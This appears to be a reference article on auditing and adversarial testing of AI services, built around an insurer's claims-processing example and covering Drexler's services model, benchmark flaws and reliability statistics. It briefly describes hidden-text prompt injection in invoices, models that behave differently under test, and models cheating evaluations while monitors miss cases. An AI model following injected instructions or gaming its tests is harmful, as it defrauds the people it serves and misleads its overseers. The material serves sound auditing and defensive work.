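# Independent auditing and adversarial evaluation of individual AI services

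## The proposal to check AI one service at a time

Independent auditing of individual AI services is an approach to AI safety in which outsiders examine the parts of a larger AI system separately, and try to make each one fail, before its owner connects it to the rest. Supporters hope a complicated system will be easier to trust if someone has already tested its parts, just as a builder trusts a beam with a known load rating. Applying this idea to AI goes back largely to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, who proposed it in 2019 as a small part of a much larger argument about what advanced AI would look like.

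A service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a user or another system through a defined interface. An insurer might settle motor claims with four such services. A driver uploads a claim form, photographs of a dented door and a garage's invoice for £2,400. The document reader turns these into fields such as policy number, date and amount. The policy checker compares the fields with the driver's policy wording and returns a decision on cover and the most the insurer owes, here £1,900 after a £500 excess. The fraud scorer returns a number between 0 and 1. The payment agent, the only one of the four that can move money, uses all of this to decide whether to send the money, ask the driver for more papers or pass the file to a human claims handler.

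The system also includes ordinary software: the upload page, a customer database, and a rule that blocks any payment above £5,000. A component is any part of the system, whether an AI service or a piece of ordinary software. Composition means connecting components so that the output or actions of one affect another.

An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by a party that neither built the service nor gains if it passes. If the insurer bought its document reader from a vendor, the vendor's test results are not an independent audit, and neither is a check by a consultant whom the vendor pays only if the reader passes.

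Auditing a service can involve several different activities. Validation is checking that a service does the job its users need. For the document reader, that means asking the claims handlers what invoices they receive, learning that many are crooked phone photos, and testing the reader on those. Verification is checking, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that a system meets a written specification. The £5,000 rule is a few lines of code, and an engineer can prove that no payment gets past it. Nobody has a comparable specification for "reads invoices correctly", so verification mostly applies to the software around an AI service and seldom to the service itself. Adversarial evaluation, or red-teaming, is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a service fail. It is needed because a reader that has handled ten thousand honest invoices correctly can still fail on a dishonest one.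 A tester might print an instruction in white text on a white invoice and see whether the reader returns the amount given in the hidden text.

### Drexler's case for testing the parts

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a growing stock of systems that each perform some task, rather than a single rational agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world at large. Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services. One of the tasks is building new services, so the stock as a whole can eventually cover anything a general agent could do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary of the same title, explained that a service in Drexler's sense works on a particular task with limited time and resources, and that what it produces is limited too.

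A bounded service can still be highly capable. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler gave the example of a translation system with better knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives than any person. All of that knowledge improves its translations, but the system still only turns one string of characters into another. Bounded services can also be agents. Drexler counts self-driving cars, which plan and act, as services because their job has an end. The payment agent also fits this description because its task ends when the claim closes.

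The argument about testing takes up less than two pages of a report of about two hundred. It rests on the observation that developers who need vision and planning combine a vision component with a planning component, so the resulting system has identifiable parts with different functions. Testers can therefore check each component separately as well as the whole system. If the insurer finds that it has overpaid a claim, someone can run the document reader alone on the same invoice to see whether the error began there. Developers can also reuse a stable, well-tested component in a new product, as the insurer might do with its reader in a home-insurance system.

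Drexler adds that developers can constrain a component without understanding how it works inside. They can limit what information it receives, what it retains between tasks, how large the model is and how much computing power it gets. This matters for outside auditors because even the developers of neural networks cannot fully explain them. An auditor who knows that the fraud scorer never receives a claimant's name can rule out that it discriminates using the name, though not that it does so in subtler ways, such as by using a postcode.

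A system with goals that reach beyond a test may perform well only in order to pass, which makes a good result hard to interpret. Drexler argues that developers can test a component, such as a model that predicts human preferences, apart from any surrounding system with "agent-level goals" and possible incentives to deceive. Suppose the fraud scorer returns 0.9 for a staged claim. The auditor can expect the same claim to get the same score in live use, provided that nothing in the scorer responds to the difference between testing and live use.

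The argument depends mostly on that proviso. Testing a component separately removes the surrounding agent, but it does not show that the component has no such tendency of its own. Whether it does depends on how its developer trained it. Drexler is optimistic because he thinks hard optimisation for a bounded task removes everything irrelevant to the task, so that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Shah agreed that services would probably stay specialised, but still worried about inner optimisers, trained systems that internally pursue goals their developers never chose. Neither had much evidence in 2019, but experiments on models that behave differently under test have since provided some.

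Drexler's last step is to have AI services check each other. Developers of complex products already compare rival designs, send them out for review and have red teams attack them, all of which need people who are independent of the designer. AI services could fill the same roles. The insurer could run a second document reader from another vendor and look at the cases where the two disagree, or use an AI service that forges invoices to test the fraud scorer. Drexler contrasts this with the argument that if very capable general agents all converge on the same knowledge, objectives and ways of deciding, having them check each other amounts to one agent checking itself. Diversity makes the checks independent, and Drexler thinks it can also prevent collusion.

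Drexler claims that each of these adversarial services "scales to the superintelligent limit", but he offers no experiment or proof. The claim is plausible where people can easily recognise a failure after it happens, such as the payment of a forged invoice. It is much less plausible where nobody can tell a good output from a bad one, because a red team then cannot tell whether it has found a failure.

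### Drexler's warning about coupled services

Drexler acknowledges that stable, well-optimised components can together implement "fully general mechanisms", so some configurations could behave badly in ways that nobody expected. He argues that developers can notice which architectures do this and avoid them, and that this is more tractable than confining a self-modifying agent that might act as an adversary by default. The comparison seems right, but his answer gives an auditor nothing to test for.

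In a later chapter on risks, Drexler warns more bluntly that coupled services may develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and that designers cannot rule this out because there is no clear line between agents and other systems. Drexler asks for research on stable, transparent designs and on what emergent agents would look like, but goes no further.

Suppose the insurer retrains all four services every month on a single figure, total payouts. The reader's borderline errors drift towards lower amounts. The fraud scorer gets harsher on claimants who rarely appeal, and the payment agent starts asking them for one more document. Each service still performs within its tolerance, but together they behave like an agent with the goal of not paying. A test of any one service would probably miss this.

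People may also build such a thing on purpose. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, asked what would stop someone from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and giving both internet access. Shah replied that the pair would still allow safety measures that an integrated agent would not, since a person could read the plan before the second service received it. That is a fair point in favour of modular systems, provided somebody reads the plan. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, expected companies to remove people from such positions for efficiency, until the services amounted to one system with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threat models.

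### Would anyone build it in parts?

Ngo's main objection is about whether there will be separate services to test. Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example is writing the essay itself, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising it along the way. It is hard to see which service would hold that impression, or what it would pass to a separate essay-writing service. Engineers can insist on modules whose roles people understand, but Ngo expected this to reduce performance, because end-to-end training was already beating hand-designed structure. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system on the final result without specifying its internal structure. Many services would also need the same underlying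 faculties, so it is more efficient to build those once, in one system.

Shah drew the same lesson from computer vision and language processing, and added that services would come first because structured approaches need less computing power. Integrated systems would then replace them, task by task, once there was enough computing power and data.

If one model handles everything from the driver's upload to the payment, an auditor can still test the whole system, but has no separate decision on cover to inspect and no fraud score to challenge. Drexler acknowledges that if end-to-end training scaled efficiently to very broad systems, their functions might no longer be "identifiable, separable, and subject to intensive training and testing".

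Another commenter under Shah's post described a middle case, in which several services, such as a translator and a keyboard corrector, could share one language model and send their errors back to improve it. The services would still be nominally separate. But Shah expected the shared internal representation to become less and less readable to people, and an auditor who cannot read what passes between two services loses much of the benefit of their being separate.

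Drexler gave several answers to the claim that integration would win. In the 2018 talk, Drexler argued that nobody could say what training a single system on everything would mean, asking what reward function would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would call that one task. Drexler also argued that components learned in depth are more robust. Road data alone will contain few examples of a child chasing a ball, whereas the wider data used to train a model of human behaviour will contain many. In emails to Shah, Drexler attributed the intuition that agents are more efficient to an "illusion of simplicity", arguing that a general agent needs all the machinery that a set of services needs, including the coordination, and that calling it one agent only hides that machinery.

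The argument about reward functions has held up least well. Large language models learned chemistry and Greek together, from the single task of predicting the next piece of text. Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and conceded that one system can evidently hold very broad abilities, which weakens the complexity argument considerably, if not decisively, and that general agents may be easier to develop than the report had suggested. But Drexler also found support for the services view in the new models. Their generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can easily adapt a general model to a narrow role by further training or just by a prompt.

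In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), Drexler points out that systems of several components had become dominant in practice. He recommends a design that resembles a well-run institution, in which competing models propose plans, people choose among them, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks and other systems monitor the results. The design's trustworthiness comes from its structure, "not from guarantees that every component be reliable". The arrangement of the parts therefore matters more than an audit of any one of them.

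### One model in four roles

The best data on what companies actually deploy comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. The findings on control favour Drexler, since 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and teams knowingly gave up capability to keep their systems reliable. But the findings on models do not look much like a world of purpose-built services. About 70% of deployed systems used off-the-shelf models with prompts and no further training of the model's weights, and 17 of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models. Although 59% of systems used multiple models, this was often for mundane reasons such as sending easy subtasks to a cheaper one.

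*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information and found that nearly all of them relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The index leaves out agents built for a single domain, so it cannot show how many narrow services exist or what they run on. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates. Agents have taken on longer tasks since 2025, so the ten-step figure in particular is probably out of date. Still, both studies show the same broad pattern of general models from a few developers being used in bounded roles.

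Drexler and Shah both expected services at this stage and disagree only about what comes afterwards, so this doesn't favor either of them. In the data, the integrated approach has prevailed within the model, but companies still divide the work outside it into roles, at least for now.

In late 2026, the insurer's four services may well be one model with four prompts. The document reader's prompt tells it to extract fields, and it has no tools. The payment agent has a longer prompt and access to the bank. The services are separate enough for component tests, since an auditor can feed invoices to the reader alone and count the errors. But the model behind the reader could also argue a coverage dispute or draft a payment order. The prompt and permissions are mainly what limit it to reading, and a mistake by the insurer's own staff can remove those limits.

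A shared model weakens independence more. Drexler wanted diverse systems to check each other, and worried that general agents with the same knowledge and objectives would be effectively equivalent. Four services built on one model come close to that. A flaw in the model, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document, can appear in both the reader and the policy checker, and a red-teaming service built on the same model may miss it. An insurer that wants a second opinion on its reader has to get it from a different model family, and there are few to choose from.

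The arrangement also changes what an auditor has to examine. An auditor learns little about the payment agent by testing the bare model, because the agent's worst failures depend on its access to the bank. Yet Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of their 30 products. An auditor also can't safely assume that results for one model version hold for the next. Pan and colleagues describe teams that keep old models running because a newer one would break prompts and workflows built for the old one. An audit of the insurer's document reader covers one model version with one prompt, one set of tools and one set of permissions, so if the insurer changes any of these, the resulting service has not been audited.

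## Defining a service's job and measuring how often it fails

An auditor cannot count a service's failures until someone has written down what a failure is. The document that does this is a contract, a statement of what a service guarantees, given stated assumptions about its inputs and surroundings. A contract for the insurer's document reader might look like this:

| | Document reader, motor claims |
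|---|---|
| Accepted inputs | One claim form, up to six photographs and one garage invoice, in English, as PDF or JPEG files |
| Required outputs | Policy number, invoice date and invoice total, or "unreadable" for a field that a person could not read either |
| Permitted side effects | One log entry per claim; no web requests, no emails, no changes to the customer database |
| Limits on use | UK motor claims without injuries, at most 2,000 an hour, with one named model version, prompt and set of tools |
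| Judge of correctness | Two claims handlers working separately, and a senior handler who settles disagreements |

The condition on "unreadable" matters because without it a document reader could avoid every error by refusing every invoice. Side effects are easy to forget for a service that only reads. But if the document reader opens a web link printed on an invoice, the auditor should count a failure even when every field comes out right. Outside the limits on use, the guarantee lapses. (Whether one service's guarantees meet the next one's assumptions is a separate matter, with its own rules.)

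The contract must also specify the unit for measuring how often the service fails. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, list several units. Failures per hour suit a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and failures per demand suit one that acts only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The document reader works on demand, so one trial is one claim. The auditor submits the whole upload, and the trial fails if the service gets any field wrong or does something the contract forbids.

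### Who decides what is correct

"The invoice total" can be ambiguous. The garage's £2,400 invoice might list £2,000 for parts and labour, £400 in VAT, a £300 deposit and a balance of £2,100, and two competent claims handlers could pick different figures as the total. If the auditor's answer key has only one of them, the document reader may lose marks because the contract is unclear. The insurer can fix this by adding a few words to the contract, such as "including VAT, before any deposit". But no added wording will settle every case for the policy checker, since experienced handlers will disagree about whether a rusted bumper counts as wear and tear.

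The best evidence of how badly judging a service's work can go comes from tests of AI coding services, even though code can be checked by running it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes unseen tests taken from the project's own repair. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group, 93 developers helped vet the set, and three reviewed each problem. Epoch AI still estimated an error rate of 5-10% in the set.

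The true figure was higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 of the problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes over details of how they were written. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One original repair fixed three bugs, and its tests check all three, but the model gets a description of only one.

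OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole set. But it amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the 500. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. By July, OpenAI had audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. VentureBeat reported that another audit, by the company Datacurve, found that SWE-bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. In a safety audit, accepting bad work is the more dangerous error because it hides failures.

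Replacing the tests with human experts doesn't remove the problem. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so a perfect service with judges like these would appear to fail about a third of the time. METR corrected for this by dividing each AI score by 68%, and still found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests. They rejected some changes for style, and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the bug. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

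METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 bug reports, and found only one report for which the tests had rejected a valid fix. This seems at odds with OpenAI's audit, probably because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are more common. METR's small sample came from three projects and included many fixes that were wrong.

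Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn the maintainer's decision into a standard that graders can apply consistently. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark, which grades a change by whether a maintainer would merge it. Maintainers of 36 projects helped to build the benchmark, spending more than 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, any one of which would stop them merging, and lesser points such as readability, which affect only the score. Some criteria cover side effects, for instance by listing the files that a change may touch or capping the number of lines. To test the grading, the author of each task tries to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass, then writes a correct solution unlike the reference one to see whether it fails. The insurer's auditor could check the claims handlers in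 the same way, by slipping in some wrong totals to see if they notice.

One of these tasks asks for a new function that prints warnings, to be used throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical today, but it will not be if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, so the maintainer made this a blocker. This requirement closely resembles what OpenAI calls a narrow test, since working code can fail it, but here someone who knows the project decided that the detail matters and that a competent contributor would see why.

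Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) goes further, with 43% more blockers and more weight on requirements that a model should infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention. Building it also showed how unreliable an answer key can be. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and an automated check found a security hole in one project's own code. At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. The new tasks are larger, so stricter criteria explain only part of the drop, but a failure rate is still hard to interpret without the contract behind it.

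### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose that the contract is clear, the judges are sound, and the document reader gets all of 3,000 test claims right. Its failure rate could still be well above zero. Let p be the chance that it fails on a claim drawn at random, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The document reader gets one claim right with probability 1 − p, and n claims in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

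$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Clean test claims | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures this allows in a million claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
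| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit means that if the document reader's true failure rate were 0.1% or more, at most one such audit in twenty would find no failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 claims are too few to tell. The limit does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor believed before the audit. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, an insurer with 200 claims a day would have an 18% chance of at least one failure on any given day and a 75% chance over a week.

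If the document reader fails once in the 3,000 trials, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%. The vendor may then fix the fault and ask the auditor to discard the failure and keep the other 2,999 results. The auditor should refuse and restart the count from zero, because the fix produces a different service. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing new failures.

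The formula also holds only if the judges catch every mistake and the trials are independent. If the claims handlers notice only half of the document reader's mistakes, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The 3,000 invoices might come from 100 garages, each with its own printed template. If the document reader gets either all or none of the invoices on a given template right, the auditor has effectively run about 100 trials, and the limit is closer to 3%.

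### When test claims differ from real ones

The bound holds only if the auditor draws the test claims from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the service receives in actual use. Suppose a fifth of live claims include a crooked phone photo of the invoice, and the document reader misreads 5% of those and makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate in use is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%, or 10,000 failures per million claims.

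An auditor who draws 3,000 claims from live traffic will get about 600 crooked photos and is practically certain to see failures. A sample of the same size from an old archive in which only 2% of the invoices are crooked photos will contain about 60, and the document reader has about a 5% chance of getting them all right. On a vendor's sample of clean scans, it will pass every time. The formula gives the same upper limit of 0.1% after any 3,000 cases without a failure, but the true failure rate on live traffic in this example is ten times higher.

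A more careful auditor would test each kind of input separately and apply 3/n to each, which would take 3,000 crooked photos to bound the failure rate on crooked photos at 0.1%. Even then, the inputs change over time. A hailstorm brings in a week of dents that look nothing like the usual ones, or a large chain of garages redesigns its invoice. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to work out its reliability in one environment from tests in another. They also mention industrial cases where predictions from representative tests held up in later use, so the method works when testers choose the sample carefully. But a home insurer can't learn much from a result for motor claims.

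Test cases can also stop being representative if the model was trained on them. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 returned the exact fix for one task when given a snippet of its description. A model that has memorized a fix will do better on that bug than on a new one of equal difficulty. Lu and colleagues keep their tasks private for this reason, and the insurer's auditor would also need private test claims, preferably new ones for each audit.

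Fraud breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because a dishonest claimant will send whichever kind of invoice works rather than one drawn at random. To account for such people, the auditor has to search for failures deliberately.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many failure-free trials. An insurer that accepts one failure in a thousand can afford this, but aviation regulators ask for far lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing would be needed for a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester who runs one copy until it fails should expect to wait 1.14 million years. Running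 10,000 copies at once cuts the expected wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a firm conclusion.

Butler and Finelli then looked at ways to shorten the wait and found that none helps enough. One is to track how the failure rate falls as developers fix bugs, and extrapolate the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar slowdown in a command and control system. They explain that testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

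Another approach is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But programs written separately don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. If one vendor's document reader misreads a smudged invoice, another vendor's probably will too. Testers could measure how often the versions fail together, but those joint failures have to be as rare as failures of the whole system, so they are just as hard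 to measure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. They found that a person who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it a 50:50 chance of running another t hours without one. Such a person would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to expect, with even odds, a billion more.

A person may have some confidence in a service before testing it, perhaps because the developer has a good record. Littlewood and Strigini show that such records help less than one might hope. If someone starts with no view of a development method, and all n of its products so far have succeeded, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more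 confidence than either alone, but not several orders of magnitude more. Mathematical proof can help with small programs, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

Their alternatives mostly change what people ask of software. Butler and Finelli see two options, lowering the requirement to a level that tests can reach or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and add that "neither option is very appealing". For the most critical systems, engineers have to use reasoning or extrapolation to choose between methods such as formal verification and voting. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surroundings so that no complex program needs to be that reliable. Engineers can put the safety-critical function in a small separate system that is simple enough to analyse, and keep it as independent as possible of the main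 one. Under the UK nuclear industry's guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, an auditor could support that figure with 30,000 demands without a failure.

The insurer already has a rule that blocks any payment above £5,000, so one bad claim can cost it no more than that, whatever the document reader gets wrong. If a person also checks every payment above £1,000, the insurer can accept a document reader that nobody has shown to have a failure rate below 0.1%.

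Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic about measurement. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is closer to Littlewood and Strigini's original position than it sounds. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, and wrote that what testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They still thought their basic message was right. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that expensive analyses claiming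 that accidents are extremely improbable are often wrong.

Cheap computing has mostly shifted the difficulty from running enough tests to trusting their results. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to test on each, would take only 16 days to test to their aviation standard. The document reader has some of this advantage, since the insurer can run many copies on old claims at any hour. But Butler and Finelli also noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging correctness had become more important, since emulators had made mass testing feasible.

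Judging the answers is probably the most expensive part of auditing an AI service. If a claims handler needs two minutes to work out the right answer for one claim, 3,000 claims take 100 hours and 3 million take 100,000 hours, or more than fifty years of one person's working time. The auditor could instead generate invoices by computer, with totals known in advance, but would then have to show that they resemble the ones drivers send.

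### Singapore's tests of deployed applications

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's media and technology regulator, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a trial of outside testing on generative AI applications already in use. Its report, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025), describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed such applications with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The applications included an airport's virtual assistant, a tool for investigating money laundering and a service that summarises medical reports. The organisers wanted complete applications tested because most existing work covered only the underlying models, and connecting a model to a company's data and processes adds places where something can fail.

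The lessons they drew were mostly about how to test, and much of the difficulty came before testing began. TechNode Global reported that the risks depended on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation, and that participants found it hard to narrow them down to specific tests. An error that is tolerable in a customer service chatbot may be unacceptable in a clinical application. The organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. A report carried by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, adds that people were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Much of the effort on coding benchmarks similarly went into deciding what to accept.

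The pilot led to two projects. One is a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the kit first covered: hallucination (a model making things up), undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The other is an ongoing version of the pilot, which opened in July 2025 and was still running in 2026. According to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies, it connects companies with specialist testers and aims to inform testing standards and support a market for AI assurance. An insurer that used the starter kit would still have to write its own contract, because a general test for hallucination does not determine whether £2,100 is a wrong answer when £2,400 also appears on the invoice.

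## Adversarial evaluation of a single service

An auditor has to forge some invoices to test the document reader against fraud, but must first decide whom the testers are imitating and what would count as a successful attack.

### From threat model to retest

A threat model describes who might attack a service, what they want and what they can reach. For the document reader, the obvious attacker is a driver who wants more money than the garage charged. The driver controls the form, the photographs and the invoice, but can't see the reader's prompt, and learns the result only when a payment or a letter arrives. A dishonest garage is more dangerous because it sends hundreds of invoices a year and can learn from the ones that get paid. The threat model also defines a successful attack. If the driver wants money, an attack succeeds when the reader returns a total higher than the printed one.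 An invoice that makes the reader return "unreadable" is a nuisance, but it doesn't count as a success because nobody profits from it.

Auditors also decide how much access and how large a budget to give the testers. They often let testers see every output immediately, even when real attackers could not. This is reasonable compensation for testers having only weeks, while real attackers have years. The budget can be a number of attempts, hours of work or an amount of computing, and results are hard to interpret if the report omits it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents succeed at more hacking tasks when evaluators allow them more computing. If an auditor uses an AI agent as the red team and it finds no flaws, the agent may simply have run out of budget.

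The evaluators then search for invoices that make the service fail. People can write the invoices by hand, a language model can write thousands, or a program can score each attempt and modify the most promising ones. Defences that pass a fixed set of tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them, so at least part of the search should respond to what the service does.

Scoring is easy for the document reader, because the testers know what total they printed. It is much harder for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, so evaluators increasingly use another model to read the record of the agent's actions. In a July 2026 study of models that cheat in evaluations, AISI refined its automated monitor to raise fewer false alarms, but still described the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The US standards agency NIST gave a similar warning, even though it had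 people check every instance of cheating that it reported. Reviewing flagged cases removes false alarms without finding the cases that were never flagged.

After a successful attack, the testers tell the developer privately, the developer repairs the service, and the testers try again. They should repeat the original attack with some variations, and also run ordinary claims, since a repair that makes the reader more sensitive to small print may also make it reject honest invoices. It helps to keep a few successful attacks secret until the retest. If the repaired reader resists the attacks its developer knew about but fails on the secret ones, the developer has fixed only the known examples and not the underlying fault. The testers also need to search for new attacks after any repair.

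### Attackers and honest mistakes

Testers can also search for ordinary errors that no one is trying to cause, for example by collecting the longest invoices, the worst photographs and the strangest layouts. The methods overlap with those of a security test, but the results mean different things.

Suppose the reader gets the total wrong when an invoice runs onto a second page. This happens in one claim in 5,000, and the average overpayment is £300. An insurer with 200 claims a day will make about 15 such errors a year and lose about £4,400, so it may sensibly decide to fix something else first.

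That calculation doesn't work for a security fault. An invoice that no driver has ever sent has cost the insurer nothing so far, but its past frequency doesn't predict its future use once someone discovers that it works. If it adds £2,000 to a claim and one garage uses it twice a week, the insurer loses about £208,000 a year. The auditor should therefore report how often an honest error happens and what it costs, but for an attack it is more useful to report how much effort it took, what the attacker gains and whether it works repeatedly.

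Some faults cause errors in ordinary use and can also be exploited deliberately. A reader that ignores credit notes will occasionally overpay honest drivers, and dishonest drivers can use the same fault to get overpaid as often as they like.

### One success and many failures

A single successful attack proves that a fault exists. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the equivalent point about dangerous capabilities, that when a system completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much. If a forged invoice showing £2,400 makes the reader return £4,400, the fault exists however many other forgeries fail. The testers need to record the exact invoice, model version and settings so that someone else can reproduce the result. The same work also warns that success in one context may not carry over to another. For example, the forged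 total might never become a payment if the policy checker caps the claim at a lower figure.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. If testers send 3,000 forgeries and the reader gets them all right, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of 0.1% on its error rate, but only for forgeries of the kind these testers produce. The attempts must also be independent and made by the same method throughout. The rule therefore doesn't apply to testers who adapt, since they choose each attempt in light of the last. If they find no errors, that shows only that they found none with the access and budget they had.

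How reassuring a clean report is depends on how good the testers are, which an auditor can partly check. The insurer could plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the reader and see how many the testers find. Their clean report on the real reader is worth little if they find only two, and more if they find nine, though the real weaknesses may be harder to find than the planted ones.

### Why a search's hit rate is not the failure rate

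Deliberate searching is still the best way to find rare faults. Suppose 1% of live claims include a credit note, and the reader gets one in 1,000 of those wrong and makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate in use is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. Testers who suspect credit notes and test only claims that include them will hit the fault 100 times as often as it occurs in use.

| | Random live claims | Only claims with credit notes |
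|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Claims needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure | About 300,000 | About 3,000 |
| Checking time at two minutes a claim | 10,000 hours | 100 hours |

At 200 claims a day, the insurer would wait about 500 days on average for the fault to appear by itself, and might not notice it then. The testers can expect to find it in a few weeks.

Suppose the testers find three failures in 3,000 claims, a hit rate of 0.1%. In this case the auditor can convert the hit rate into a failure rate for live traffic, because the testers drew their claims from a recognisable part of that traffic, the 1% of claims that include a credit note. Multiplying 0.1% by 1% gives 0.001%, or ten failures per million claims, plus any failures among the other 99%. If there are none, reporting the hit rate as the reader's failure rate overstates it by a factor of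 100.

No such correction exists for invoices that the testers invented. Their share of live traffic may be zero today and large next month if a driver posts the trick online. The hit rate can therefore be too low as well as too high.

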